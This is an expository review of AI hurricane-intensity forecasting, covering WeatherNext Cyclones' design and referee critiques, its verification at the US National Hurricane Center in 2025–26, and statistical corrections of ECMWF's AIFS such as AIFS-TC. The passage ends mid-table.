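Training on storm records could have made the model accurate on a 28-km grid in two ways. It could have improved the weather fields, so that the simulated storms became stronger, or it could have taught the network to estimate a storm's real strength from weather fields that remained too weak. The developers ran two tests on 2023 forecasts, without shifting the forecasts to match observations.

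One test compared the full model with a version trained only on weather, using storms identified in each model's weather fields. Training on storm records made almost no difference to the intensity forecasts. It improved the track forecasts slightly, but the improvement was statistically significant only from a little over five days ahead. The sample shrank from 1,524 forecasts at one day to 400 at seven. Because the test estimated wind from central pressure, the intensity result suggests that training on storm records did little to lower the central pressure of the simulated storms.

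The other test used the full model and compared storms read from its weather fields with storms read from its separate cyclone maps. The cyclone maps gave consistently smaller intensity errors, in samples of 1,502 forecasts at one day and 383 at seven days. They also improved the track at short lead times, when rounding a storm's position to the nearest grid point causes a noticeable part of the error.

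So the improvement in intensity came from the separate cyclone output. The network evidently learned that certain patterns of wind, temperature and moisture on a coarse grid go with a 120-kt storm, for example, even if the strongest wind in the weather field is much lower. Statistical-dynamical models such as SHIPS have long done something similar with a few chosen predictors, but the network takes in the full weather fields and learns which features to use.

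Results from a smaller version of the model support this. This version is a single network with a grid of one degree, or about 111 km, on which a hurricane's core disappears almost entirely. Its intensity forecasts were worse than the full model's but still mostly better than those of the earlier models in the comparison, including HAFS. According to Google DeepMind, how the models forecast so accurately at such coarse resolution is an open research question.

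### What the referees questioned

One referee pointed out that the cyclone values never influence the simulated weather. kashif's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a developer's adaptation of the released model for other software, discards the cyclone maps before each new step. The model may therefore forecast a 140-kt hurricane while the weather it carries into the next step contains a much weaker one. The referee considered the system a global weather model with a cyclone diagnostic attached, and thought the term "paradigm shift" in the manuscript was overstated.

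The authors agreed that the cyclone values do not feed back, and toned down some of their language. They defended training on both kinds of data together, arguing that with fewer than 5,000 storms on record, a separate cyclone model would have too little data, whereas a joint model can use what it learns from decades of global weather.

This is plausible, but their tests don't establish it for intensity. They compared the learned cyclone output only with a conventional, untrained tracker. A more informative comparison would be with a second network, trained on the storm records to estimate intensity from the finished weather forecast. It could also reuse the layers of an existing weather model, so it wouldn't have to learn from the storm records alone.

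The lack of feedback could also make a storm's strength jump about, because the network estimates intensity afresh at each step from the two preceding weather states, without knowing the intensity it gave six hours earlier. The authors replied that such jumps would have caused many false alarms for rapid intensification, which they did not see, and that forecasters had not reported any jumps. They could not rule out small inconsistencies. They left out the previous intensity partly because the real-time storm reports available at the start of a forecast differ from the reviewed records used in training. The observed intensity therefore enters only afterwards, through the shift.

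The same referee objected to comparing the average of 50 forecasts with a single run of a physics-based model. Averaging cancels random errors, so an ensemble mean has an advantage even if its members are no better than the single run. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this advantage in the paper's supplement, but argue that forecasters routinely use ensemble means and that NHC scores them alongside single runs in its reports. In their reply to the referee, they also mention comparisons using individual members, but these comparisons are not in the published supplement.

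A rough estimate of this effect assumes a well-calibrated ensemble, in which the real storm behaves like one more member. If the members scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of σ, so does the outcome. The mean then has a root mean square error of about σ, while a single member has one of √(σ² + σ²), or 1.41σ. If mean absolute errors follow the same ratio, an error of 11 kt for the mean corresponds to about 16 kt for a typical member, close to HWRF's 15 kt in the comparison above.

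Averaging might therefore account for most or all of the lead over single regional runs, so the result doesn't show that one run of the network forecasts intensity better than one run of a regional hurricane model. The comparisons with ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast avoid this problem because they compare ensembles with ensembles. For users, the network's ensemble mean is still a better forecast than a single regional run, and HAFS's grid is so fine that running a large ensemble of it would take too much computing power.

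Another referee asked about using American intensity estimates for every ocean. The developers chose these estimates because they use one-minute winds everywhere, and added an explanation to the paper. The training data also include a wind value based on estimates from the Chinese, Indian, Australian and Réunion agencies. The developers converted each agency's estimates to the American scale with a linear formula and averaged the results, but they did not score the model on this value.

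Training and testing the model on the same source gives it an advantage over physics-based models. If American analysts consistently underestimate the winds in a certain kind of storm, the network learns to do the same and scores well, while a physics-based model's correct forecast appears too high.

The referee also asked whether the model might wrongly apply what it learned from the well-observed Atlantic to basins with poorer records, such as the North and South Indian Ocean. The authors called this a valid concern but answered that the weather data are of uniform quality worldwide, that the storm records cover all basins, and that the maps for 2023 and 2024 show consistent improvements everywhere. The maps are some evidence against large failures, since a model that treated every cyclone as an Atlantic hurricane would probably do badly somewhere. But they can't reveal a bias that the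 model shares with the storm records, because the errors they show were measured against those same records.

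## The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons at the US National Hurricane Center

Google's developers tested WeatherNext Cyclones retrospectively on the storms of 2023 and 2024. NHC forecasters had its output in real time in 2025, the first season in which the centre used AI models operationally. The model appears in NHC's tables as GDMI, which is the mean of its ensemble, shifted like other early guidance to match each storm's observed intensity.

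Cangialosi and colleagues scored GDMI alongside the conventional models in NHC's annual verification. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper on GDMI, so they aren't fully independent of it, but they apply the same long-established rules to every model. In the Atlantic, GDMI forecast intensity better than any physics-based model up to four days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did so only up to two days ahead, and at five days the best regional hurricane model was much more accurate.

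### Intensity errors in the two basins

The Atlantic season had only five hurricanes, but three reached Category 5, more than in any other year except 2005. About a tenth of all forecasts involved rapid intensification. The Decay-SHIFOR baseline's average error at five days was 37.8 kt, compared with 19.9 kt in 2020–24. In the eastern Pacific, the baseline's errors were smaller than usual at most lead times, which suggests those storms were easier to forecast.

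The tables give the mean absolute error in maximum wind for forecasts that every model made. The first covers the Atlantic.

| Forecast, Atlantic 2025 (kt) | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| GDMI | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| HAFS-A (HFAI) | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| ECMWF's IFS (EMXI) | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
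| Baseline (Decay-SHIFOR) | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 174 | 137 | 104 | 78 | 59 |

The second covers the eastern Pacific.

| Forecast, eastern Pacific 2025 (kt) | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| GDMI | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| HAFS-A (HFAI) | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
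| ECMWF's IFS (EMXI) | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Baseline (Decay-SHIFOR) | 11.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI had a smaller error than all four regional models (HAFS-A, HAFS-B, HWRF and HMON) at every lead time up to 96 hours. Its error was a little over 3 kt smaller than HAFS-A's at both 48 and 96 hours, but this advantage was gone by 120 hours. From 36 to 96 hours, it also beat all four consensus aids in the comparison, which is unusual for a single model. NHC's figures support the view of Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, that by the end of that Atlantic season the model was one of the best at predicting a storm's path and strength, as reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

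In the Atlantic, the errors of GDMI and the official forecast were within 1 kt of each other from 24 to 96 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. At 12 hours, the official forecast was about 1 kt better in both basins, perhaps because forecasters can use the latest observations, while GDMI comes from a run that is at least six hours old. The forecasters also had access to GDMI, so the comparison doesn't show how people and AI perform separately.

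Hurricane Erick, which struck southern Mexico at Category 3 in June, was one of the early storms missing from the eastern Pacific comparison because GDMI was not yet available. NHC's forecasts badly underestimated how fast Erick would strengthen before landfall. New models most need testing on storms like this, but the 2025 scores don't show how well GDMI would have forecast Erick.

### Skill at five days

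Skill takes account of how difficult the storms were. At 120 hours in the Atlantic, GDMI's skill was

100 × (37.3 − 21.9) / 37.3 = 41%

and in the eastern Pacific it was

100 × (24.3 − 16.7) / 24.3 = 31%

GDMI therefore had more skill in the Atlantic, although its error there was 5 kt larger.

| Forecast | Skill at 120 h, Atlantic | Skill at 120 h, eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 45% | 42% |
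| GDMI | 41% | 31% |
| HAFS-A | 42% | 51% |
| ECMWF's IFS | 5% | −7% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. They are based on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of those are for the same few storms because NHC makes a new forecast every six hours. A five-day forecast can be scored only if the storm lasts at least five days. A ten-day storm yields 21 such forecasts, so three storms of that length could account for all 59 in the Atlantic.

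Suppose the 49 eastern Pacific forecasts came from six storms, and the difference between the two models' errors varied from storm to storm with a standard deviation of 10 kt. The average difference would have a standard error of 10/√6, or about 4 kt. HAFS-A's lead was 4.7 kt, so on these assumptions it could easily be luck. The 0.1 kt difference in the Atlantic is too small to favor either model.

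The tables contain other signs that the five-day results are unreliable. HAFS-A's error in the eastern Pacific fell from 13.8 kt at three days to 12.0 kt at five, although forecasts don't normally become more accurate further ahead. The storms that lasted long enough to be in the five-day sample probably happened to suit the model. The ranking of the four regional models also changed between basins. At five days, HMON had the smallest error in the Atlantic (20.0 kt) but the largest in the eastern Pacific (18.3 kt), while HWRF was the worst in the Atlantic and second best in the eastern Pacific.

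The evidence for GDMI's advantage at 48 hours is stronger, because the samples are more than twice as large and it beat HAFS-A in both basins. When each basin is weighted by its number of forecasts, the average error at 48 hours is 11.9 kt for GDMI and 14.2 kt for HAFS-A. At 120 hours, it is 19.5 kt for GDMI and 17.4 kt for HAFS-A. GDMI was probably the better model for about the first two days of a forecast in 2025, and the season probably had too few long-lived storms to determine which was better at five days.

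In 120-hour forecasts for the eastern Pacific, GDMI predicted storm tracks more accurately than HAFS-A but intensity less accurately. GDMI's average track error was 87 nautical miles, compared with 163 for HAFS-A.

### Which physics-based model?

ECMWF's model had no intensity skill in the eastern Pacific at any lead time. In the Atlantic it did worse than the baseline, a guess based on past storms, up to 60 hours and slightly better after that, with a skill of no more than 8%. Since the shift makes up for the model's weak starting storms, the error comes mainly from the changes in strength that it forecast.

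The same table supports different conclusions about GDMI depending on which model it is compared with. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, GDMI's error was about half that of ECMWF's model, which is often regarded as the best global model, and about a fifth smaller than that of HAFS-A. Five days ahead in the eastern Pacific, GDMI's error was 36% smaller than that of ECMWF's model but 39% larger than that of HAFS-A.

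The American GFS is also a weak baseline. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) described DeepMind's model as the star of the season and said the GFS "stumbled to new lows". At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the GFS had about 12% intensity skill, compared with 46% for GDMI. GDMI's lead over the regional models, which are a more demanding comparison, was smaller and did not last to day five.

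Even among regional models, the choice of comparison model matters. Picking the best of the four at each lead time after the results are known favours the physics-based side, because one of the four is likely to do well by luck. A forecaster in August can't know that HMON will turn out best at five days. Over 2023–25 as a whole, HWRF and HMON were the best individual models in the Atlantic at most lead times, but in 2025 both versions of HAFS generally outperformed them. The three-year ranking does not include GDMI. It is fairer to choose the comparison model in advance, and HAFS is the obvious choice because it is the current American hurricane model.

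### Rapid intensification

NHC's full report evaluates rapid intensification forecasts over the 2023 to 2025 seasons combined. Its discussion of the results doesn't mention GDMI, which became available only in June 2025. In both basins, the official forecast detected more episodes than any of the real-time models and had the highest critical success index, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

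*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) includes GDMI in a separate comparison for the 2025 Atlantic season. It plots each model's detection rate and critical success index for the storms that intensified rapidly. The official forecast scored higher than every model on both measures. GDMI's result was so close to HWRF's that their symbols overlap.

That is a modest result for GDMI, because its average errors were much smaller than HWRF's (9.4 kt compared with 12.5 kt at 24 hours in the Atlantic). Most of that advantage must have come from ordinary cases, in which a storm's strength changed slowly, and it didn't lead to better detection of the dangerous ones.

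One likely reason is that GDMI is an average. Suppose 60% of the members strengthen a storm by 40 kt in a day and the other 40% strengthen it by 5 kt. The mean is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 5 = 26 kt, which is below the 30-kt threshold. NHC's method would count this as a forecast of no rapid intensification, although most members predicted it. The developers' tests avoided this problem by using the share of members that predicted rapid intensification. NHC's result therefore applies only to the average and may understate how well the full ensemble can forecast rapid intensification.

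The comparison covers only one season, and some of the observed intensities were still provisional. It includes only storms that intensified rapidly, so it may leave out false alarms for storms that never did. That would make any forecast that often predicts rapid intensification look more accurate than it is.

### Erin and Melissa

Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* lists the largest 24-hour wind increases for four Atlantic hurricanes: 75 kt for Erin, 55 kt for both Humberto and Melissa, and 50 kt for Gabrielle. Erin's increase was two and a half times the threshold for rapid intensification.

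James Franklin, a former branch chief at NHC, compared the common models and the official forecast over the whole life of Erin in August. GDMI had the smallest intensity errors in forecasts up to three days ahead and remained competitive up to five, according to WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). But these errors are averages over all the forecasts for Erin, and the 75-kt jump affected only some of them, so a model could miss much of the jump and still have the lowest average error if it handled the rest of the storm well.

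Melissa, in October, was the deadliest storm of the season and a harder test. Five days before it reached Jamaica, it was a tropical storm with winds of 40 kt, and NHC forecast that it would strengthen to 125 kt, a Category 4 hurricane, over the western part of the island. It made landfall on 28 October with winds of 160 kt, which ties the Atlantic record, after strengthening by 105 kt in 72 hours. The forecast was 35 kt too low, but NHC had predicted an increase of 85 kt, which would have seemed reckless a decade earlier, and had given Jamaica early notice of a major hurricane.

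Nearly three days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, NHC was forecasting that it would reach Category 5. NHC had never before made that forecast for a storm that was still a Category 1 hurricane. Melissa killed 45 people in Jamaica and caused $8.8 billion in damage there, by preliminary figures.

GDMI's track forecasts for Melissa were about as good as the official ones or slightly better. For intensity, Reinhart reports that the official forecast had smaller errors up to 96 hours than all the guidance, including GDMI and the physics-based models. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute some of this success to the models, writing that better regional models and the arrival of AI ensembles had made forecasters more confident about issuing aggressive intensity forecasts.

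Bolder forecasts by NHC didn't always improve on the guidance. Official intensity errors were large for Jerry, which didn't strengthen as predicted, and for Humberto while it was intensifying rapidly. Over the whole Atlantic season, the official forecasts had little bias up to three days, but at five days they were 8.8 kt too low on average. In the eastern Pacific they were 5.7 kt too low. NHC publishes the size of the AI model GDMI's errors but not their bias, so its verification doesn't show how much of the error came from forecasting storms too weak.

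### A new tracker in mid-season

Google began publishing its forecasts on 12 June 2025. On 25 September, between Erin and Melissa, it updated the model that forecasters received. It replaced the tracker, which reads each storm off the network's cyclone maps, but left the network unchanged.

The old tracker calculated a storm's wind by averaging over part of the wind map, giving more weight to cells where the network predicted a higher probability of a storm. The new tracker uses the wind at the storm's centre and has a pruning step to stop the forecast position from jumping.

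Averaging can make the reported intensity too low because each cell of the wind map holds the strength that a storm would have if it were centred there. Suppose the central cell has a value of 120 kt, and nearby cells, where the storm would be less favourably placed, have 100 kt. If the old tracker gives half the weight to the central cell and half to the others, it reports 110 kt, which is 10 kt below the network's forecast.

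NHC's usual shift would correct some errors of this kind but not all. If the old tracker read every wind 8% too low, a 60-kt storm would appear as 55 kt, and the shift would add the missing 5 kt to the whole forecast. The shifted forecast would be exactly right for a storm that stayed at 60 kt. But if the network strengthened the storm to 150 kt, the tracker would read 138 kt and the shift would raise that to 143 kt, still 7 kt too low. The errors left after the shift would therefore be largest for the storms that strengthen most.

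Alet and colleagues measured the new tracker's effect by applying both trackers to the network's output for the 2025 season. The new tracker brought "noticeable improvements in intensity" and very large improvements in the extent of strong winds. Comparing GDMI's scores before and after 25 September would not have isolated the tracker's effect, because the storms also differed.

NHC scored the forecasts as it received them, so its 2025 result for GDMI averages the errors of two versions. That is the right score for judging how useful the guidance was to forecasters that season, but it probably slightly understates the newer version's accuracy.

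Unlike the real-time score, a score from rerunning the season with the new tracker may not be fully independent. The developers changed the tracker after much of the season had passed, and if they looked at those storms while designing the change, the early part of the season is no longer an independent test.

The change of tracker can't explain the individual results for Erin and Melissa. GDMI's excellent forecasts for Erin came from the old tracker, and its intensity forecasts for Melissa, which were less accurate than the forecasters', came from the new one.

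It may also explain a small part of the gap between the three-day intensity error of about 11 kt that Google DeepMind (2026) reports for 2023–25 and the average of nearly 14 kt from NHC's two tables for 2025. The difficulty of the Atlantic season is probably the larger cause, since the baseline's three-day error there was 65% above its average for the previous five years. A single season's error in knots depends as much on how hard the storms were to forecast as on how good the model is.

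### The 2026 season

In 2026, by contrast, a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, suppressed storms in the Atlantic and favoured them in the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes, eight of them major, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Genevieve, Lowell and Polo reached Category 5.

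Franklin compared the models again during the season, this time pooling the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. As of 6 September, GDMI's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the HCCA consensus aid was the most accurate. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports these results and describes GDMI's intensity forecasts as impressive compared with those from HAFS. GDMI had a much clearer advantage in forecasting track, with errors up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days.

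The Atlantic's first hurricane of the year did not form until 7 October, so these figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. For strong storms, they effectively cover only the Pacific, so the natural comparison is the 2025 eastern Pacific season, when HCCA also had smaller intensity errors than GDMI at every lead time. The same result in two seasons makes it more likely that the consensus is better in that basin.

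Consensus aids can include AI models, as IVCN now does, so HCCA's success doesn't show that physics-based models are better than AI. GDMI's good results against HAFS may be more informative. If they held at four and five days, where GDMI did worse in the eastern Pacific in 2025, that would suggest the 2025 result was partly due to chance. Franklin's comparison also left out ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI counterpart, whose forecast storms were far too weak in 2025.

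The September figures do not include Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane after its winds had reached 120 mph (about 104 kt). Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, writes that the conventional models tended to forecast a weaker, slower storm with landfall farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. The AI models tended to forecast a stronger, faster storm, which was closer to what happened.

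The scores published for Isaias measure track, so they don't show that AI forecast its intensity better. Track and intensity errors are also hard to separate in such a case. A model that gets a storm's path and speed wrong takes it over different water and through different winds, and may forecast the wrong strength for that reason alone. The European and American physics-based ensembles forecast that Isaias would reach land at least 24 hours later than it did. They are also global ensembles, which are a weak baseline for judging intensity forecasts.

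The September figures almost certainly leave out Polo as well, since storms are named alphabetically and Norbert was still active on 10 September. Polo's pressure fell to 892 hPa, the second lowest on record in the eastern Pacific, making it one of the year's most interesting cases for a model whose predecessors underestimated the intensity of strong storms. Lowry's October update extends the track comparison but gives no new intensity results. No intensity comparison for the full season appears to have been published by early December 2026. NHC dated its final verification of the 2025 season 30 March 2026, so the 2026 figures, including Polo and Isaias, may not be available until spring 2027.

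## Correcting the European AI model's weak storms

Developing a purpose-built model like WeatherNext Cyclones takes a specialist team and a lot of computing power. Leaving an existing AI model unchanged and correcting its intensity forecasts afterwards takes less of both. AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, is a good candidate. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS forecasts cyclone tracks substantially better than the centre's physics-based model but tends to underestimate intensity. Its grid is coarse, at 31 km, and its training rewards blurred forecasts.

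*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) measured AIFS's wind errors on 70 storms from 2025. The mean absolute error was 28.9 kt and the bias was −28.8 kt, so almost every forecast was too low. The paper's correction, also called AIFS-TC, cut the mean absolute error to 10.8 kt, about the same as that of WeatherNext Cyclones.

### Predicting the error instead of the storm

Adding 29 kt to every AIFS forecast would remove the average bias but leave large errors. The forecasts were 39.7 kt too low on average in the North Atlantic and 10.9 kt too low in the North Indian Ocean, so this correction would leave Atlantic forecasts about 11 kt too low and make North Indian forecasts about 18 kt too high. AIFS-TC instead estimates a separate correction for each forecast.

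A tracker first finds the storm in the AIFS output and reads off its wind and pressure. Two kinds of machine-learning model then estimate the errors in those values, using the AIFS forecast and the real-time estimate of the storm's position and strength.

One kind of correction uses decision trees. A tree sorts forecasts into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the forecast pressure is below a certain value, and assigns a typical error to each group. Gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that remain after the earlier trees. The trees in AIFS-TC use 112 predictors calculated from the AIFS forecast and the storm record.

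The other kind is a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in maps. It receives 33 of the predictors, along with patches of the AIFS forecast centred on the storm. The patches show wind, temperature, humidity and the height of the pressure surfaces at four levels, from roughly 1.5 to 12 km up.

AIFS-TC adds a weighted average of the two estimates to the original forecast:

corrected wind = AIFS wind + 0.6 × tree estimate + 0.4 × network estimate

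Suppose AIFS forecasts 55 kt, the trees estimate that this is 42 kt too low, and the network estimates 37 kt. The corrected forecast is 55 + (0.6 × 42) + (0.4 × 37) = 95 kt.

Each estimate is the average of five versions of the model. Allen and colleagues divided the training storms, from 2016 to 2024, into five groups, then trained each version on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They kept all the forecasts for a storm in the same group, because successive forecasts for one storm are so similar that splitting them between groups would make the test too easy. Wind and pressure have separate models, so the system contains 20 models.

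Cases of rapid intensification counted double during training. Suppose that in ten similar situations, three storms strengthened by 40 kt and seven did not change. If training minimises squared error, the best single forecast is the average, a rise of 12 kt. Doubling the weight of the three storms that strengthened raises this to (6 × 40 + 7 × 0) / 13 = 18.5 kt, still well short of the 30-kt threshold for rapid intensification.

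Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, designed, programmed, trained and evaluated the whole system in a few hours. Allen specified the goal, the data and the scoring in ordinary language, and the researchers checked the results. Claude's first solution was too complicated, so the researchers had it simplify the design, which it did without making the forecasts worse.

### Results for the 2025 storms

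The table gives the mean absolute error in maximum wind, with the bias in brackets, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. Each row compares the forecasts on the same cases. Official NHC forecasts exist only for the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, and the rapid-intensification row covers only those two basins.

| Wind error and bias, 2025 (kt) | AIFS | AIFS-TC | WeatherNext Cyclones | Official forecast |
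|---|---|---|---|---|
| All basins | 28.9 (−28.8) | 10.8 (−1.9) | 10.2 (−4.2) | – |
| North Atlantic | 39.7 (−39.7) | 11.7 (−4.0) | 10.6 (−3.6) | 11.9 (+0.2) |
| Eastern Pacific | 31.8 (−31.8) | 10.6 (−2.5) | 10.8 (−5.3) | 9.8 (+0.9) |
| Western Pacific | 22.4 (−22.3) | 9.8 (+1.5) | 9.0 (−2.0) | – |
| North Indian | 10.9 (−10.9) | 4.7 (+0.1) | 4.6 (−0.9) | – |
| Southern Hemisphere | 25.0 (−24.9) | 10.7 (−9.7) | 11.4 (−11.0) | – |
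| Rapid intensification | 71.1 (−71.1) | 20.9 (−19.5) | 23.8 (−23.0) | 20.1 (−19.7) |

For central pressure, a positive bias means that the forecast storms were too weak.

| Pressure error and bias, 2025 (hPa) | AIFS | AIFS-TC | WeatherNext Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All basins | 11.6 (+10.2) | 7.9 (+1.5) | 7.8 (+3.4) |
| North Atlantic | 19.2 (+18.8) | 10.7 (+5.4) | 10.8 (+6.3) |
| Eastern Pacific | 12.2 (+10.7) | 7.2 (+1.0) | 6.7 (+3.2) |
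| Western Pacific | 8.4 (+6.6) | 7.0 (−1.1) | 7.0 (+1.3) |
| North Indian | 3.7 (+2.4) | 3.1 (−0.3) | 2.9 (−0.1) |
| Southern Hemisphere | 10.3 (+9.6) | 8.6 (+7.7) | 9.1 (+8.7) |
| Rapid intensification | 38.0 (+38.0) | 18.8 (+17.2) | 20.8 (+18.6) |

The correction reduced the global wind error by 63% but the pressure error by only 32%. AIFS's pressure forecasts were already much better than its wind forecasts, as is usual for coarse models.

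AIFS-TC's global bias is small partly because its regional errors cancel. Its storms were slightly too strong in the western Pacific but nearly 10 kt too weak in the Southern Hemisphere, where the bias accounts for most of the error. WeatherNext Cyclones also made storms too weak there. The two systems were built separately, so the cause may be that year's southern storms or the storm records used to train and score both systems.

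Globally, the wind errors of AIFS-TC and WeatherNext Cyclones did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Nor did those of AIFS-TC, WeatherNext Cyclones and the official forecast in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined. This doesn't prove they are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for AIFS-TC's error in those two basins runs from 9.3 to 12.4 kt, so a real difference of 1 kt could easily go undetected in one season.

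AIFS-TC had slightly smaller errors at short lead times and WeatherNext Cyclones had slightly smaller errors at long ones, but the differences were again within the range of chance. AIFS-TC may have done better at short range because it receives the storm's observed strength at the start of the forecast, while WeatherNext Cyclones gets that information only through the shift that NHC applies later. Allen and colleagues scored both systems as late guidance, without that shift, so applying it to the WeatherNext forecasts could reduce or reverse AIFS-TC's short-range advantage.

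The comparison is also a little unfair to the official forecasts, because human forecasters issue theirs before either model's new run is available. When the researchers retrained AIFS-TC to work with a 12-hour delay, its results did not change significantly. They have not yet built a version with the six-hour delay that is normal for NHC's early guidance.

Allen and colleagues point out that WeatherNext Cyclones is an ensemble, whereas AIFS-TC corrects a single run. This difference probably disadvantages AIFS-TC less than it seems, because a correction trained to minimise error learns the typical outcome of many similar forecasts, so its output behaves somewhat like an ensemble mean.

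None of these results compares AIFS-TC directly with a regional hurricane model. Since WeatherNext Cyclones beat HAFS at the shorter lead times in 2025, a similarly accurate system would probably also compete with HAFS at those lead times, but this inference is indirect.

### Rapid intensification and the strongest storms

The largest improvement was in rapid intensification, where the wind error fell from 71.1 to 20.9 kt. In ECMWF's account, Maier-Gerber and colleagues put the corrected error at about 23 kt. The corrected figures may differ because the 20.9 kt figure covers only the two basins with official forecasts.

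An error of 20 kt is still more than one hurricane category, and nearly all of it comes from forecasting storms that are too weak. The official forecasts had almost the same bias in these cases, although they had almost none overall. Part of this bias is unavoidable in a single best estimate, as in an ensemble mean. Because AIFS-TC produces only a single number, it also can't give a probability of rapid intensification.

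The ranking for these cases is very uncertain. AIFS-TC's 95% confidence interval runs from 14.8 to 29.3 kt, which includes the errors of both WeatherNext Cyclones and the official forecast. The evidence on the strongest storms is even more limited, because all Category 5 cases in the two American basins came from two storms.

Allen and colleagues show three forecasts in detail. Typhoon Fung-wong peaked near 115 kt, and AIFS-TC followed its rise and fall almost exactly, while WeatherNext Cyclones forecast a peak roughly 25 kt too high. AIFS-TC also captured the slow weakening of Typhoon Ragasa after its Category 5 peak. For Hurricane Melissa, every system forecast too low a peak. Uncorrected AIFS did not produce a hurricane-strength storm in any of the three cases. These are selected examples, so they illustrate how the correction works but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

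### Where the missing strength comes from

AIFS's winds seem to have an upper limit, like Pangu-Weather's in the Guangdong trial. AIFS-TC can still distinguish strong storms from one another to a useful degree, so it must be using information other than the forecast wind.

Some of AIFS-TC's accuracy comes from using the storm's observed starting strength, but this can't explain most of it. NHC's Decay-SHIFOR baseline also uses the starting strength, yet its one-day error for 2025 was larger than AIFS-TC's Atlantic error averaged over lead times up to seven days, and its five-day error was about three times as large. The samples are not identical, but the gap is very large.

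Gomez and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2025 study of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2. They trained several corrections on the AI forecasts and others on the ERA5 weather at the start of each forecast instead. Both kinds also used the observed wind and pressure at that time. The corrections that used the AI forecasts did better, so the forecasts must have contained useful information about how the storm's strength would change.

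Even a linear regression, which simply multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results, could extract some of this information. It used only nine inputs:

- the highest wind and lowest pressure in the forecast, and the range of each across the region
- the lowest height of the 500-hPa pressure surface and the range of temperature at 850 hPa
- the lead time, and the storm's observed wind and pressure at the start

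A small neural network with the same nine inputs did better still. Two larger networks, an ordinary convolutional network and a U-Net, received whole maps instead of summary numbers. A U-Net combines broad patterns with fine detail. The table gives the networks' normalised root mean square errors (lower is better) for 2020, which was not in the training data.

| Correction | Pangu-Weather | FourCastNet v2 |
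|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Convolutional network | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| U-Net | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The map-based networks did worse than the small network because they overfitted, learning details of the training storms that did not apply to others. With Pangu-Weather, the convolutional network's error was 0.12 on the training data but 0.63 on the validation storms. The researchers tried several standard remedies, but none solved the problem.

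They had only five years of training data, and their maps were 60 degrees wide. They centred each map on the storm's starting position to avoid relying on a tracker, so the map had to be large enough to contain the storm several days later. AIFS-TC uses much smaller patches that follow the forecast storm, and gives the convolutional network less weight than the trees. These choices probably make overfitting less likely, but AIFS-TC can't correct a forecast if the tracker loses the storm.

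The small network had the best overall scores but was not best in every case. For Cyclone Claudia, which formed near Australia in January 2020, the linear regression best predicted the rise and fall of the winds five days ahead, though with wide uncertainty. The small network's prediction range did not include the peak.

These results fit the finding that WeatherNext Cyclones estimates intensity much better from its separate cyclone maps than from its simulated weather. A coarse model can forecast a storm's broad circulation and the surroundings that let it strengthen, even when the model's grid and training weaken the strongest winds. Weak winds in an AI forecast are therefore poor evidence that the model failed to predict the storm's development. However, a correction cannot recover what the forecast never contained, such as a sudden change in the inner core that leaves no trace in the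 wider weather.

### Rebuilding the storm's core

AIFS-TC corrects only the maximum wind and central pressure. It doesn't strengthen the storm on the forecast map, so it can't show where the damaging winds will be. Two Chinese systems, FuXi-TC and 3DTCR, are designed to rebuild the storm itself from forecasts by the AI model FuXi. Both were trained on simulations by WRF, a widely used physics-based regional model.

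*3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative model of the same name that follows the forecast storm with a window about 1,000 km wide and fills it in at a spacing of 3 km. The model starts from random noise and turns it into a detailed storm that fits the coarse forecast. The researchers first trained it to turn ERA5's storms into the WRF versions of the same storms, then adapted it to FuXi's forecasts. In the second stage, they lined up the centres of the forecast and simulated storms. Without this step, errors in position would have led the model to blur storms, as they do in ordinary squared-error training.

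Liu and colleagues tested 3DTCR on 2,242 forecasts for the western North Pacific in 2024, at lead times of up to five days. The table shows their results converted to knots. The values for 3DTCR and ECMWF's model are calculated from the percentage improvements they report.

| Western North Pacific, 2024 | Root mean square wind error (kt) | Bias (kt) |
|---|---|---|
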